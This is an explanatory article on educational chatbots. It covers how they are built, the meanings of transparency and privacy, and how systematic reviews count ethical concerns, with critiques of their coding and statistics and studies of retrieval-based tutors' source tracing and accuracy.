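# Transparency, privacy and trust in educational chatbots: what reviews and experiments report

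## What educational chatbots are and which concerns they raise

An educational chatbot is a program that converses with students or staff in ordinary language for an educational purpose. Schools and universities use these programs to explain course material, help students with decisions about courses and money, and answer routine administrative questions. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT also counts as an educational chatbot when a student uses it to learn, for example by asking it to explain photosynthesis. Researchers repeatedly raise three concerns: students may be unable to see where an answer comes from, may not know what happens to the text they type, and may trust the program more or less than its accuracy warrants. Systematic reviews, which search for papers by a stated procedure and summarise them, count how often each concern appears.

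Definitions of "chatbot" vary a little. *Future directions for chatbot research* (Følstad, Araujo and colleagues, 2021) defines a chatbot as any conversational agent that gives access to information and services through everyday language, by text or voice. *Are We There Yet?* (Wollny, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) adds that a chatbot simulates a human conversation partner. Other writers use the word only for text-only programs, or for programs that only make small talk, and papers on much the same technology use terms such as "dialogue systems" or "pedagogical agents". A literature search that uses only one of these terms will miss some relevant papers.

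### Tutoring, advisory and administrative chatbots

A tutoring chatbot explains course material, asks students questions about it or gives them feedback. A current example is Beacon, which Gray and Hobbs (2026) built for programming students at Bath Spa University in England and describe in *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support*. It answers only from teaching materials that staff have approved, and it gives staged explanations and pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language) instead of finished solutions. Gray and Hobbs had in mind students who are stuck but hesitate to ask a lecturer because they are anxious or afraid of looking foolish.

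An advisory chatbot helps students decide or act on courses, careers, enrolment, money or support services. Wollny and colleagues describe a case in which students complete the whole enrolment process by talking with a chatbot. An administrative chatbot answers routine factual questions about a course or campus. Their example is a program that gives exam dates and office hours.

Advice and administration overlap. Wollny and colleagues class the enrolment chatbot as administrative assistance, and they put a chatbot that recommends teammates in a separate "mentoring" role, alongside programs that help students plan and reflect. One workable way to separate advice from administration is by what the student does next. A wrong answer about office hours wastes a walk across campus, but a wrong answer about an enrolment deadline can lose the student a place on the course. Advisory questions also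 tend to involve the student's own record or finances, so the student has more to lose and more private information to reveal.

### How widely students use them

Nearly all British undergraduates now use AI. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), a report for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, is based on a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time students. In that poll, 95% used AI in at least one way, up from 66% in the 2024 survey, and 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work. The 95% is a broad measure that includes translation tools, grammar checkers and automatic captions. A closer measure of educational chatbot use is the 61% who had used an AI assistant to explain concepts while preparing assessed work.

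Chatbot use varies more among school pupils. PISA is a test of 15-year-olds run every few years by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took the 2025 test. *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, published in September 2026, reports that 46% of students in OECD countries use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. The chapter *Student school life and beyond* reports that about one in five students use AI for schoolwork almost daily, while 14% never or almost never use it for any of the purposes in the questionnaire. All these usage figures are self-reported.

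### The path of a message

When a student asks a chatbot, "Can I take notes into the statistics exam?", the message enters through an interface, such as a text box on a course page, a messaging app or a voice assistant. A dialogue manager then keeps track of the conversation and selects the next step. If the student adds "and a calculator?", the dialogue manager has to connect this to the statistics exam. The content of the answer comes from a knowledge base or a model, and the student receives it through the interface. Chatbots that look the same on screen can produce this content in very different ways.

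A rule-based chatbot follows patterns that its designers wrote by hand. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, published in 1966, for example, turned users' statements into questions. In a university chatbot, one rule might link the words "exam" and "notes" to a fixed reply from the exams office. If the student writes "cheat sheet" instead, no rule applies, and the program asks the student to rephrase or shows a menu of buttons.

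A retrieval-based chatbot also holds a set of human-written answers, but it selects among them statistically, usually by intent classification. Developers collect many ways of asking the same thing, label them with an intent such as "materials allowed in exam", and train a classifier on the examples. The classifier scores each new message for every intent, and the program returns the reply for the highest-scoring one. The chatbot can therefore answer a question about a "cheat sheet", provided the examples include something like it. Platforms such as Google's DialogFlow and the open-source Rasa provide ready-made tools for this, and on the simplest platforms staff with little or no programming skill can build and maintain a chatbot.

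Some systems do without labelled intents and measure similarity directly. The program converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. It then computes the cosine of the angle between the student's question *q* and each stored question *d*:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

A value near 1 means that the two vectors point in almost the same direction. The program picks the stored question with the highest value, which can still be the wrong one, such as a question about last year's statistics exam or another department's. Unless the developers set a minimum value, the program returns that question's answer however low the value is.

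A large language model is trained on very large amounts of text and writes each answer piece by piece instead of choosing from a stock of replies. It does not necessarily draw on an identifiable source. The dialogue manager mainly assembles a prompt from the developers' standing instructions, the conversation so far and the new message. The model then computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, the program selects one and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. A department's rule for a particular year's exam may well be missing from the training text, but the model can still produce a fluent paragraph on what statistics exams usually allow. Gray and Hobbs attribute fabricated answers, known as hallucinations, to this procedure, because the systems predict likely sequences of words and do not retrieve verified facts. In 2021, Følstad and colleagues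 still described generative chatbots as a research topic. Students now meet this kind most often, though many current assistants can also search the web before they answer.

In retrieval-augmented generation, the system first searches chosen documents for relevant passages, and a language model then writes an answer from them. For the exam question, the system would find the handbook's paragraph on permitted materials and add it to the prompt with the question, and the model would write a reply.

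Caccavale, Gargalo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Teaching and Learning*, describe one such path from end to end. Their chatbot serves a master's course at the Technical University of Denmark on manufacturing standards in the pharmaceutical, biotech and food industries, where students practise an audit by questioning a fictional company. Teachers used to play the company, but groups may now choose the chatbot instead. When a group types a question on a laptop, the program uses cosine similarity to find the closest match in a database of questions from earlier audits, then adds the teacher's answer to that question to the prompt. A language model words the reply. If the students ask for a document, the program opens it in a pop-up window. The team chose a small model, FLAN-T5 base, because it strays little from the text in the prompt, and ran it locally on a single graphics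 card. Afterwards the students received the documents and a transcript.

The method shifts the risk of error to the search. If the search fetches the wrong passage, the model will phrase the wrong rule as fluently as the right one.

Many chatbots mix these designs. *A didactical-driven teacher assistant for a dimensional modeling course* (Brisson, Segarra and Smits, 2026) describes a tutor for a French-language course on dimensional modelling, a way of organising data for analysis. Fixed modules detect what the student wants, link the question to concepts in the course and select a teaching approach. The language model then only puts the result into words. The paper's reason for this design concerns transparency, since teachers and researchers have trouble tracing or reproducing the choice between a hint, an example and a full explanation when a language model makes it implicitly.

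### Who is involved

A single exchange with an educational chatbot can involve up to five parties. The student types the question and acts on the reply. The teacher may supply the course material and is usually responsible for what students learn. The institution buys or builds the chatbot and sets the terms on which students use it. The chatbot vendor sells and runs the product, and the model provider supplies the language model inside it.

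One organization can fill several of these roles, or several organizations can divide them. In the Danish course, the teaching department did nearly everything. It built the program, downloaded an open-source model and ran it on its own equipment, so no message had to go to an outside company. When a university buys ChatGPT licences, OpenAI is both vendor and model provider. When a tutoring company builds its product on another firm's model, the student's text passes through two companies, and the university may have a contract with only one of them.

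A student with a personal account has no institution between them and the chatbot provider. Advance HE, a British higher-education charity, reports that 38% of students in Stephenson and Armstrong's survey said their institution provided generative AI tools, up from 23% in 2025 and 9% in 2024. ChatGPT was by far the most common, followed by Microsoft Copilot, and some students named models their university had developed. Since 95% of students use AI in some form, a large share rely on tools they found themselves, under terms they accepted on their own.

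The arrangement determines who could answer a student's questions about the chatbot. A lecturer can vouch for the handbook but probably not for how the search ranks its paragraphs. A vendor can explain the search but may know little about how the model provider trained the model.

### Three meanings of "transparency"

Writers on educational chatbots use the word "transparency" for three separate things, and a good deal of confusion follows from that.

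One concern is disclosure, meaning whether students know that a machine is answering. In their most recent trial, Caccavale and colleagues told the six students in advance that they would be using AI and obtained their consent. ChatGPT is obviously a machine, so disclosure matters more on a university help page, where the same chat window may connect a student to a program in the evening and to a staff member in the morning.

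Answer transparency is how far a student can see what an answer is based on and how reliable it is. *BLADE* (2026) describes a tutoring chatbot that shows its sources beside each reply, as textbook excerpts and timestamped lecture transcripts, so a student can listen to the relevant part of the lecture. A rule-based chatbot could easily offer something similar, since a person wrote every reply, though its designers may not have thought to show who. A language model on its own gives students much less information about where an answer comes from. Gray and Hobbs point out that these models are so large and complex that users can hardly tell which sources influenced the output, and so have difficulty judging when to trust it.

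The remaining sense, data transparency, is how far a student can see what data the system collects, who receives it, how long they keep it and what they use it for. Caccavale and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, warn that opaque data collection could lead to misuse of student information and reduce trust.

A chatbot can be transparent in one way and not in another. An office-hours chatbot may disclose that it is a machine and give replies that anyone can check against the department's web page, yet log each question under the student's login without saying so. A model that runs on the department's own computer may keep every message on site but give no sources for its answers. A university's assurance that its chatbot is "transparent" therefore means little unless the university specifies the kind of transparency.

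### Privacy, trust and how the concerns connect

Privacy concerns who learns what about a student and what they then do with it. It differs from secrecy because a student can share information and still have privacy. A student who tells a welfare adviser about a debt keeps their privacy if the adviser uses the information to arrange help, but loses it if the news reaches the lecturer who marks the exam. With a chatbot, the information includes what the student types, as well as the login, the time and the pattern of mistakes over a term. Gray and Hobbs call Beacon's support private in the sense that a student can ask a basic question without a lecturer or classmates looking on, but who can read the stored conversation depends on the operator.

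Trust is a person's willingness to depend on something they cannot fully check when they have something to lose. Reliance is the act of depending on it, such as using a chatbot's answer. The two can differ, since a student may say they distrust chatbots and still hand in a chatbot's solution when a deadline is close. The goal is calibrated trust, which is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not, so more trust is not always better. A student might reasonably trust a chatbot to define standard deviation but doubt its answer about this year's exam rules.

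Students have to decide whether to trust a chatbot's answers and whether to trust the people who run it, and each decision depends on a different kind of transparency. Sources beside a reply help a student judge that reply, but judging what the vendor does with the conversation requires data transparency. Misjudging one can still affect the other. A student who finds the explanations good may start to confide in the program, although good explanations are no evidence of careful data handling. A student who worries about surveillance may type less and so get vaguer help, even from a system that works well.

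The aims can also conflict. A teacher needs to read real conversations to find out whether a chatbot gives correct answers, and an institution that wants reliable answers has good reason to keep those conversations. But the records also contain questions that hesitant students typed because no lecturer was present.

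## How systematic reviews find and count ethical concerns

General statements about the field's concerns usually come from systematic reviews, because there are too many papers on chatbots in education for one person to read. A review team searches for papers, screens out those that fail stated criteria, and codes the rest by assigning each to themes such as privacy or bias. It then counts the papers under each theme. Most teams follow PRISMA, a checklist and flow diagram for reporting these steps, which lets readers see how the team chose its papers. A team can follow PRISMA and still include weak papers.

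The counts in a systematic review describe a body of literature, and each step of the review procedure affects them. *Navigating ethical considerations and implications of AI chatbots in higher education* (Al-Shamaileh, Hammady and colleagues, 2026) is a good example because it lists its search terms and the papers behind every count.

### Searching and screening

In July and August 2024 the team searched eight databases, including Scopus, Google Scholar and PubMed, for papers from 2014 to 2024. They published the search strings for Scopus and IEEE Xplore. In each string, a paper had to match three groups of terms. The first group was "chatbot", "generative AI" or "ChatGPT", and the last was "higher education" or a word such as "university" or "college". The middle group had two versions, one with ethics terms ("ethics", "ethical issues" or "ethical challenges") and the other with terms about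 institutional responses, such as "policy", "guideline" or "strategy".

These search terms limit which papers the review can include. The search finds a study of a "conversational agent" or a "pedagogical agent" only if the record also contains a term from the first block. It could miss an experiment on whether students tell a tutoring chatbot about their health, since the abstract might mention neither ethics nor policy and so match nothing in the middle block. The word "strategy" also brings in papers on learning strategies, which probably account for some of the irrelevant records that the team had to remove.

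The searches returned 4,943 records. Covidence, a program for managing reviews, removed 2,524 duplicates, leaving 2,419. Three reviewers independently read the titles and abstracts and discarded 2,062. They read the remaining 357 papers in full and rejected 248, for example because they did not discuss ethics or were about schools. That left 109 papers, or 4.5% of the unique records. To be included, a paper had to discuss ethical issues clearly, and the three reviewers settled borderline cases by discussion.

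### Coding and counting

Two researchers first extracted data from a pilot batch of papers, compared their results and settled on a coding scheme. They drew the themes from the papers by labelling recurring ideas and merging overlapping labels until they had ten ethical challenges. Since a paper could fall under several themes, the shares below add up to far more than 100%.

| Ethical challenge | Papers | Share of 109 |
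|---|---|---|
| Academic integrity and misconduct | 73 | 67% |
| Privacy and data security | 43 | 39% |
| Overreliance and loss of critical thinking | 36 | 33% |
| Accuracy and reliability | 33 | 30% |
| Bias and discrimination | 29 | 27% |
| Emotional and social wellbeing | 16 | 15% |
| Effects on educators and jobs | 12 | 11% |
| Transparency | 12 | 11% |
| Equity and inclusivity | 6 | 6% |
| Intellectual property and authorship | 5 | 5% |
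| No mention of an ethical challenge | 5 | 5% |

A paper can appear under several themes, so adding two rows together can count it twice. Al-Shamaileh and colleagues add two rows this way when they write that accuracy and bias together appear in over 60 of the 109 papers. The rows add up to 62, but 16 papers appear in both, so the number of separate papers is 46, or 42%.

The transparency row also covers less than its name suggests. The team uses "transparency" to mean whether users can understand how a system arrives at its output, which is close to answer transparency. They treat students' inability to tell what happens to their data as a privacy concern. Seven of the 12 transparency papers also appear under privacy. The 11% figure for transparency therefore leaves out much of the literature on data transparency.

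The "no mention" row is odd, because the screening rules should have excluded papers that mention no ethical challenge. One paper in that row, "Yang & Li, 2024", also appears under privacy, overreliance and bias. The reference list has only one entry for those surnames and that year, an article on ChatGPT for learning a second language, so the team recorded the same paper both as raising three concerns and as raising none. They may have confused it with an article by Yang, Dong and Yu from the same year on the ethics of ChatGPT in education, which they put under the same three themes.

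Removing Yang and Li from the privacy row would lower its count only from 43 to 42, but there are other slips of this kind. A second table, on what chatbots mean for students, lists three papers both under a theme and under "no mention". Its privacy row has 15 papers instead of 43 because the question was narrower. Two of those 15 are missing from the 43, although a paper that raises privacy as a risk to students presumably also raises it as an ethical challenge. The count could reasonably be a few papers higher or lower than 43.

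How often would a second team reach the same codes? Al-Shamaileh and colleagues report only three disagreements during the whole extraction and give no statistic for agreement. For rare themes, simple agreement says little. Suppose two coders each gave the transparency label to a random 11% of papers. They would agree on 0.11 × 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.89 of them, or about 80%, without having read a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

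κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of papers on which the coders agree and *p*ₑ the share on which they would agree by chance. The two random coders would score about zero, and perfect agreement scores 1. Yan, Sha and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and Ethical Challenges of Large Language Models in Education*, reported a kappa of 0.75 for screening titles and abstracts and 0.73 for full texts. Before dividing up the coding, their two coders tested their agreement on 20 papers and continued until kappa passed 0.80.

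### What a share of 39% cannot mean

The 39% for privacy is a share of papers selected for discussing ethics, so it is not an estimate of how often research on university chatbots in general deals with privacy. If there were, hypothetically, 1,000 papers on university chatbots and only these 43 raised privacy, the share would be 4.3%. The 39% is even less suitable as an estimate of the share of universities with a privacy problem, or of students who have suffered from one.

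The sample also covers a narrow period. Of the 109 papers, 48 date from 2023 and 58 from 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and the search ended in August 2024, so the sample mostly records what academics wrote in the first two years of ChatGPT. Plagiarism was the obvious topic then, and 67% of the papers discussed it. Concerns about accuracy refer to models that companies have since replaced. Al-Shamaileh and colleagues interpret the growth in papers as heightened recognition of ethical challenges. Researchers could equally have been writing more about chatbots in general, and the review doesn't give the total number of chatbot papers for comparison.

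The team also did not appraise the quality of the 109 papers because, they say, no single checklist suits a mix of empirical, conceptual, policy and theoretical work. They relied instead on peer review and on having several reviewers at each stage. They also cite guidance that thematic analysis does not need statistics on agreement between coders, but that is a separate matter from the quality of the papers. As a result, an experiment, a student survey and an essay each add one to the count.

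A smaller review suggests that quality appraisal is possible even when the papers are of different types. *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of ChatGPT in University Teaching* (Arroyo-Bello, González-Toledo and colleagues, 2025) started from 649 records on health sciences courses and kept 18. Two reviewers graded the primary studies with the Mixed Methods Appraisal Tool, which has five criteria for each type of study, and used a separate framework for review articles. All 18 papers were empirical studies or reviews, which made them easier to appraise than Al-Shamaileh and colleagues' 109, which also include conceptual, policy and theoretical papers.

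Arroyo-Bello and colleagues also checked for double counting, because five of their 18 papers were themselves reviews. They compared the reference lists, found that between 15% and 31% of the references in each overlapping review also appeared in another, and took this overlap into account. Al-Shamaileh and colleagues report no such check, although at least nine of the 109 papers in the larger review are themselves reviews, judging by their titles. Three of these (by Ali and colleagues, Alshahrani and colleagues, and Dube and colleagues, all from 2024) count towards the 43 privacy papers. One survey in which students worry about their data could therefore be counted once on its own and again through each review that cites it.

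### Reviews from before ChatGPT

These concerns predate ChatGPT, but earlier reviews had little direct evidence on them. *Chatbots applications in education* (Okonkwo and Ade-Ibijola, 2021) reviewed 53 papers, but its passage on trust, transparency and privacy relies on a single work, Ruane and colleagues (2019), a general paper about conversational agents that does not study schools or universities. The argument may well apply to education, since a program that stores conversations does so in any setting. But citing the 2021 review for "privacy concerns about educational chatbots" presents a general warning as though someone had observed the problem among students.

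Yan and colleagues reviewed a broader and more technical literature of 118 peer-reviewed papers from 2017 to 2022 in which researchers used language models to automate an educational task. Most of these papers are not about chatbots. The large majority used BERT, an early language model that researchers mainly trained to sort and score text, and 74 covered classification tasks such as sorting forum posts. A few systems held conversations, including a chatbot for university admissions and a simulated patient for medical students. The review's findings are dated because it stops at the end of 2022, but it covers transparency and consent in more detail than many later reviews.

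To rate transparency, the team borrowed an index by Chaudhry, Cukurova and Luckin (2022) with three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** the system is transparent to AI researchers and practitioners.
- **Tier 2:** it is transparent to experts and enthusiasts in educational technology.
- **Tier 3:** it is transparent to educators and parents.

Yan and colleagues placed 109 of the 118 papers no higher than Tier 1 and the other nine at Tier 2. None reached Tier 3.

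In practice the tiers largely reflect who took part in the research. The nine papers reached Tier 2 because people outside the development team had judged the output. Some students tried to tell generated text from human text, others filled in surveys or gave interviews, and in two papers experts rated generated content. A student who completes a satisfaction survey does not learn much about where an answer comes from, and the reviewers themselves point out that these participants knew little about how the systems worked. The index has another gap that they acknowledge, which is that it does not consider transparency to students. (In their results they nonetheless describe Tier 3 as covering students along with teachers and parents.)

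Even Tier 1 is generous, because AI specialists could not have rebuilt many of the systems it counts as transparent to them. Only 11 of the 118 papers released both code and data. Another 12 released only code, 20 released only data, and 75 released neither.

None of the reviewed studies that fine-tuned a model on students' writing, meaning that they trained it further on that text, explained how the researchers had obtained consent or protected the data. Yan and colleagues suspect that consent is often part of the terms that students accept when they enrol on a platform. They suggest that a student might then post a phone number in a course forum for group members and a model trained on that post could later reproduce the number, though they report no case of this. Some researchers may have obtained proper consent without reporting it, but readers could not tell, which is itself a failure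 of data transparency.

In *A meta systematic review of artificial intelligence in higher education*, Bond, Khosravi and colleagues (2024) examined 66 reviews from 2018 to July 2023, two thirds of them systematic. Of the 66, 47% covered AI in higher education generally, and another 29% focused on profiling and prediction, such as forecasting which students will drop out. Bond and colleagues concluded that future research needs to pay more attention to ethics, method and context. The reviews did not have to discuss ethics to be included, and only the last months of the period fall after the release of ChatGPT. This may explain why the conclusion seems to conflict with the later finding that papers on university chatbots repeatedly raise ethical problems.

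### What later reviews found

Since then, the terms for ethical concerns have become standard. *Navigating Ethical Complexities in Educational AI*, a preprint that reviews work from 2022 to 2025 on generative chatbots in schools and higher education, names four main ethical domains: student data privacy, academic integrity, algorithmic bias and institutional governance. Transparency has no domain of its own, and it is also near the bottom of the 2026 table. Other teams, which have reviewed administrative chatbots or the methods for evaluating educational chatbots, count different things.

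Two reviews from 2025 show how much the counting method can affect the results. Liu, Latif and Zhai (2025), in *Advancing Education through Tutoring Systems*, reviewed 86 papers on tutoring software and tutoring robots, from 1972 to 2024. They rated each paper as having "high", "minimal" or "no" ethical concerns. "High" means the paper identifies serious risks, such as overreliance on AI or misleading answers. "Minimal" means it acknowledges a problem and offers a safeguard, such as a button that lets users delete their chat history. "No" means it either states that there are no concerns or does not identify any.

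This last rule gives the best rating to papers that don't mention ethical concerns. If two teams build tutors on the same language model and only one warns students that it may invent facts, the team that gives the warning gets the worse rating. By this measure, 60% of the papers on computer-based tutors and 60% of those on systems that combine several modes of interaction had no ethical concerns, compared with 40% for talking robots. Liu and colleagues also describe computer-based tutors as raising minimal ethical concerns, but the ratings cannot establish that. They are more accurate in their discussion, where they write that many studies collect extensive student data without thoroughly examining how it is managed or protected. The 2023 review made a similar complaint about consent.

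Their screening figures also don't add up. Removing 15 duplicates from the 340 records found should leave 325, but the paper reports 252. The difference of 73 is the number of records removed in the next step, so the team may have subtracted the same records twice when reporting the figures. The final set of 86 does not depend on this arithmetic.

For *Identification and Categorization of the Top 100 Articles*, Bernstein, Ramsamooj and colleagues (2025) searched Web of Science in March 2024 for papers on ChatGPT, Bard (now Google's Gemini) and large language models, and kept the 100 most cited. Of these, 26 concerned education. Two of the researchers noted topics as they read and counted how many papers covered each one. Of the 26 education papers, 21 (81%) discussed ethical concerns, mainly academic dishonesty, but only three (12%) discussed privacy. Seven dealt with possible harm to students'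 learning and performance, and 17 proposed solutions.

### Why the shares differ

| Review | Papers | How a paper got in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Shamaileh and colleagues | 109, nearly all from 2023–2024 | It discussed the ethics of chatbots in higher education | Privacy in 39%, transparency in 11% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | 26 on education | It was among the 100 most cited papers on language models | Ethics in 81%, privacy in 12% |
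| Liu and colleagues | 86, from 1972–2024 | It dealt with a tutoring system | "No concerns" in 40% to 60%, by type of system |
| Yan and colleagues | 118, from 2017–2022 | It used a language model for an educational task | 92% transparent at most to AI specialists |

Privacy appears in 39% of the papers in one review and 12% in another, and most of the gap probably comes from how each review selected its papers. Scholars who set out to write about ethics tend to go through the familiar list of problems, which includes privacy. Papers become highly cited for other reasons, such as being early and broad, and the early papers on ChatGPT in education were mostly about cheating. The sample of 26 papers is also small, so if one more of them had raised privacy, the share would be almost four percentage points higher.

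The field a review draws on also affects how many ethical concerns it finds. Liu and colleagues drew 290 of their 340 initial records from the digital library of the ACM, a society of computer scientists. Papers there mostly report on building and testing systems, and many of the researchers who write them would not consider ethics part of their job. The technical papers in the 2023 review come from similar venues.

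The results also depend on how reviewers treat papers that don't discuss ethics. Suppose a paper describes a tutoring chatbot that stores every conversation but never mentions ethics. Al-Shamaileh and colleagues would screen it out, so it would not affect their percentages. In the citation-based review, it would stay among the 26 papers and lower the percentage for privacy. Liu and colleagues would classify it as having "no ethical concerns", while Yan and colleagues would treat the omission as the problem.

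Counts also depend on the coding rule, because "discusses privacy" can mean a sentence or a chapter. Some categories are also harder to apply than others. When Bernstein and colleagues asked GPT-4 to classify their 100 papers, it agreed with them on the field of study for 92% of papers but on the type of research for only 47%, even though the prompt listed the types. This result reflects GPT-4's abilities in 2024, and perhaps also how much room such categories leave for judgement.

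### A mention of harm and evidence of harm

A paper can be counted under privacy for stating in its introduction that chatbots raise privacy issues, reporting that surveyed students worry about their data, showing that students type in sensitive details, or documenting a case in which someone's conversation reached a person who should not have seen it. All four count equally, although only the last is evidence of harm.

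Half of the 100 most cited papers on language models across all fields are of types that do not normally report new data. Bernstein and colleagues classed 23 as narrative reviews, 16 as opinion or editorial pieces and 11 as theoretical or conceptual papers. Only one was an interventional study, in which researchers change something and measure the effect.

Reviews can also code a paper under a different concern from the one its measurements bear on. One of the 109 papers, by Cheng and colleagues (2024), investigated how ChatGPT performs on accounting cases that teachers set as coursework. Its results are evidence about accuracy, yet the paper is listed under academic integrity and not among the 33 accuracy papers. The choice makes sense, since a student could cheat with a model that can do the homework. But anyone looking for error rates in the accuracy row would miss the paper.

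The 2026 review comes closest to documenting privacy harm in its discussion, where Al-Shamaileh and colleagues mention nearly exponential growth in violations at universities in countries such as China and Vietnam. One of the two works they cite for this is a doctoral thesis on data breaches at universities in Saudi Arabia. University breaches do happen and could expose chatbot logs, but the passage does not identify a breach that involved a chatbot.

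How often a problem is reported can also overstate or understate how serious it is. Academics easily notice plagiarism because they mark the essays. Students will usually never find out that a vendor has used or passed on their conversations, so a small number of reported privacy incidents would be weak evidence that few occur. Papers mention some problems often because authors expect reviewers to look for them, and others rarely because the people affected do not write papers. For example, 77 of the 109 papers do not discuss what chatbots mean for administrative staff.

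Yan and colleagues give an example of stronger evidence from a neighbouring topic. In 2023, after universities had run more than 38 million student submissions through its AI detector, the plagiarism-software company Turnitin disclosed that the detector produced more false positives (students' own writing marked as machine-made) in real use than in its laboratory tests. This disclosure is stronger evidence than a hundred papers that mention "risks of AI detection", because it reports a measured error in a product that institutions were already using, and the people it could harm are identifiable.

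### The case for mapping reviews

The reviewers would say they were mapping the field, not measuring harm. Yan and colleagues call theirs a scoping review, which researchers use to chart a new and fast-moving field and identify its main concepts, methods and challenges. Researchers doing scoping reviews often don't assess the quality of individual studies, because they want the broad picture. Al-Shamaileh and colleagues similarly defend their choice as an attempt to map issues and perspectives. For that purpose an essay is as useful as an experiment, since both show what people in the field are thinking about.

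A team that had accepted only rigorous studies in 2023 would have had few papers left, and it would have missed concerns that nobody had yet had time to test. Mapping also helps to find gaps in the research, such as the one on administrative staff. A better example is the 2023 review's finding that the papers it covered did not explain consent. The reviewers could establish this by looking for an explanation that the papers should have included, without weighing one study against another.

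Repeated mentions may also carry some weight as evidence. The 109 papers come from more than 40 countries, and if researchers had independently noticed the same problem in their own classrooms, it would be worth taking seriously even without a controlled study. But some of the 109 papers are themselves reviews, and passages like the 2021 one that rests on Ruane and colleagues suggest that a fair number of the mentions are not independent observations.

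Counting how often papers mention ethical concerns can map what they discuss, but it can't rank the concerns by importance. Al-Shamaileh and colleagues conclude that privacy is "not a peripheral issue but a central ethical challenge" because it came second in their table. Privacy may well be central, but a frequency count among papers selected for discussing ethics cannot show that. The count does support the claim that papers from 2023 and 2024 on the ethics of university chatbots often mentioned privacy, and mentioned cheating more often still.

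The most useful part of such a review may be its lists of the papers behind the totals. Readers could use them to correct a figure like "over 60" without repeating the search, and to separate the general warnings among the 43 privacy papers from the surveys and documented incidents.

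## How a student can check where an answer comes from

Few of the reviewed papers deal with answer transparency, but developers can build it into a chatbot and researchers can measure it. How much a student can check depends first on how the chatbot produced the answer.

### What each design leaves to trace

Suppose a student asks again about taking notes into the statistics exam. If a rule-based chatbot replies, its developers can find the rule that matched and the person who wrote the answer. A help desk could look these up too, but the student sees them only if the chatbot displays them.

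Answers from a chatbot that selects stored text can be traced in much the same way. In the Danish audit exercise, a small language model rewords a teacher's earlier answer, so staff can compare the reply with the original. Caccavale and colleagues also send students the transcript, and three students gave this as a reason for choosing the chatbot over a teacher. Someone still needs to check the stored text. CourseChat, a tutor for business students at the University of Lethbridge in Canada, holds 435 prepared quiz questions, each with a key, a hint, an explanation and a source excerpt. Shapiro and Lindemann (2026), in *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education*, report that the questions passed software checks but no instructor had yet approved them.

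Students have the least to check when a chatbot generates text without a source. A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and no record links a sentence it writes to the documents that shaped it. If a student asks for a source, the model generates a reference the same way it generated the answer, and the reference may not exist. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Tutor, Not Solver*, encountered this problem in early trials of PeteChat, a tutor for a Python course at Purdue University in the United States. Further training on course material doesn't solve it. The PeteChat team trained its model on syllabi, lecture notes and past exams with solutions, but answers that draw on this training don't include page references. Shapiro and Lindemann kept course content in a searchable index partly for this reason.

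When a chatbot cites sources, students can open them. The citations show what the search retrieved, which may differ from what the model used. *Multi-sourced AI Tutor for Non-Native English Speaker Students* (2026) describes a tutor for a course forum. Human judges assessed how it handled 91 posts. The search found at least one helpful passage for 71% to 89% of posts, depending on the type of question. Correctness was about 98% or higher in three of the groups reported, so some correct answers probably relied little on the retrieved text.

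### Retrieval-augmented generation, step by step

*Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes each stage of JAMN Bot, which answers students' questions about postponing an exam. The team, at MacEwan University in Canada, first splits its policy documents into passages of about 1,500 characters. Neighbouring passages overlap by 100 characters, so a cut is less likely to separate a rule from its exception. The program then converts each passage into a vector and stores it.

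Pattern-matching rules first check each question for misuse. The program then converts the question into a vector and retrieves the six stored passages closest to it by cosine similarity. A small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, receives the question and those passages, with an instruction to use nothing else, and writes the answer. The student can see on screen which document and section the retrieved text came from.

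Any of these stages can fail, and the student may still see a fluent paragraph. For instance, the search may fetch the wrong passage because students' real questions are often too short to search on. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, tested the search behind an administrative chatbot at Warsaw University of Technology with two sets of questions. Google's NotebookLM generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents, and 89 students supplied 322 that they had recently needed answered. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' questions, such as "Session end date?", averaged 6.8.

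The right page was among the top five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions, but for 53% to 55% of the student questions that had a single source page. Always returning the five most requested pages would have done as well on those student questions.

Follow-up questions also make the search harder. A student who has just read about net present value may type "Can you show me that with numbers?", which doesn't name the topic. Shapiro and Lindemann added a step that works out the topic from the recent conversation. In five of their courses, the old method kept the intended topic in only 14 to 24 of 60 follow-ups in an offline check, while the live system with the new step kept it in 54 to 60.

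A model can misread a passage even when it has the right one. When Shapiro and Lindemann tried a larger model on 12 fixed cases, it turned a qualified benefit of holding cash into a guarantee. Because the source was relevant, a reader would have noticed the error only by comparing the answer with the source. The model had to supply exact quotations, which software checked against the sources. Nine of the 12 answers passed this check, including one with a materially wrong claim.

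An answer can be supported by a chatbot's source documents and still leave out the condition that decides a student's case. Three people scored JAMN Bot's answers to 43 test questions from 0 to 2 for groundedness (whether the documents support the answer) and for correctness. The answers averaged 1.63 for groundedness and 1.24 for correctness. On the ten questions about deferral policy, they averaged 2.00 for groundedness but only 1.37 for correctness.

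The raters all agreed on groundedness for 90% of the items they scored but on correctness for only 56%, so even people with the documents in front of them found correctness harder to judge. The team wrote the documents itself, loosely modelling them on MacEwan's policy, so the scores are weak evidence of how the program would handle a real university's rules.

### Refusals that look like failures

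Of the 322 student questions from Warsaw, 157 could not be answered from any single page, because they needed live data or personal details, or were too vague. For many of these, the chatbot's best reply is to say that it cannot answer and name an office that can, but to the student that looks much like a broken search.

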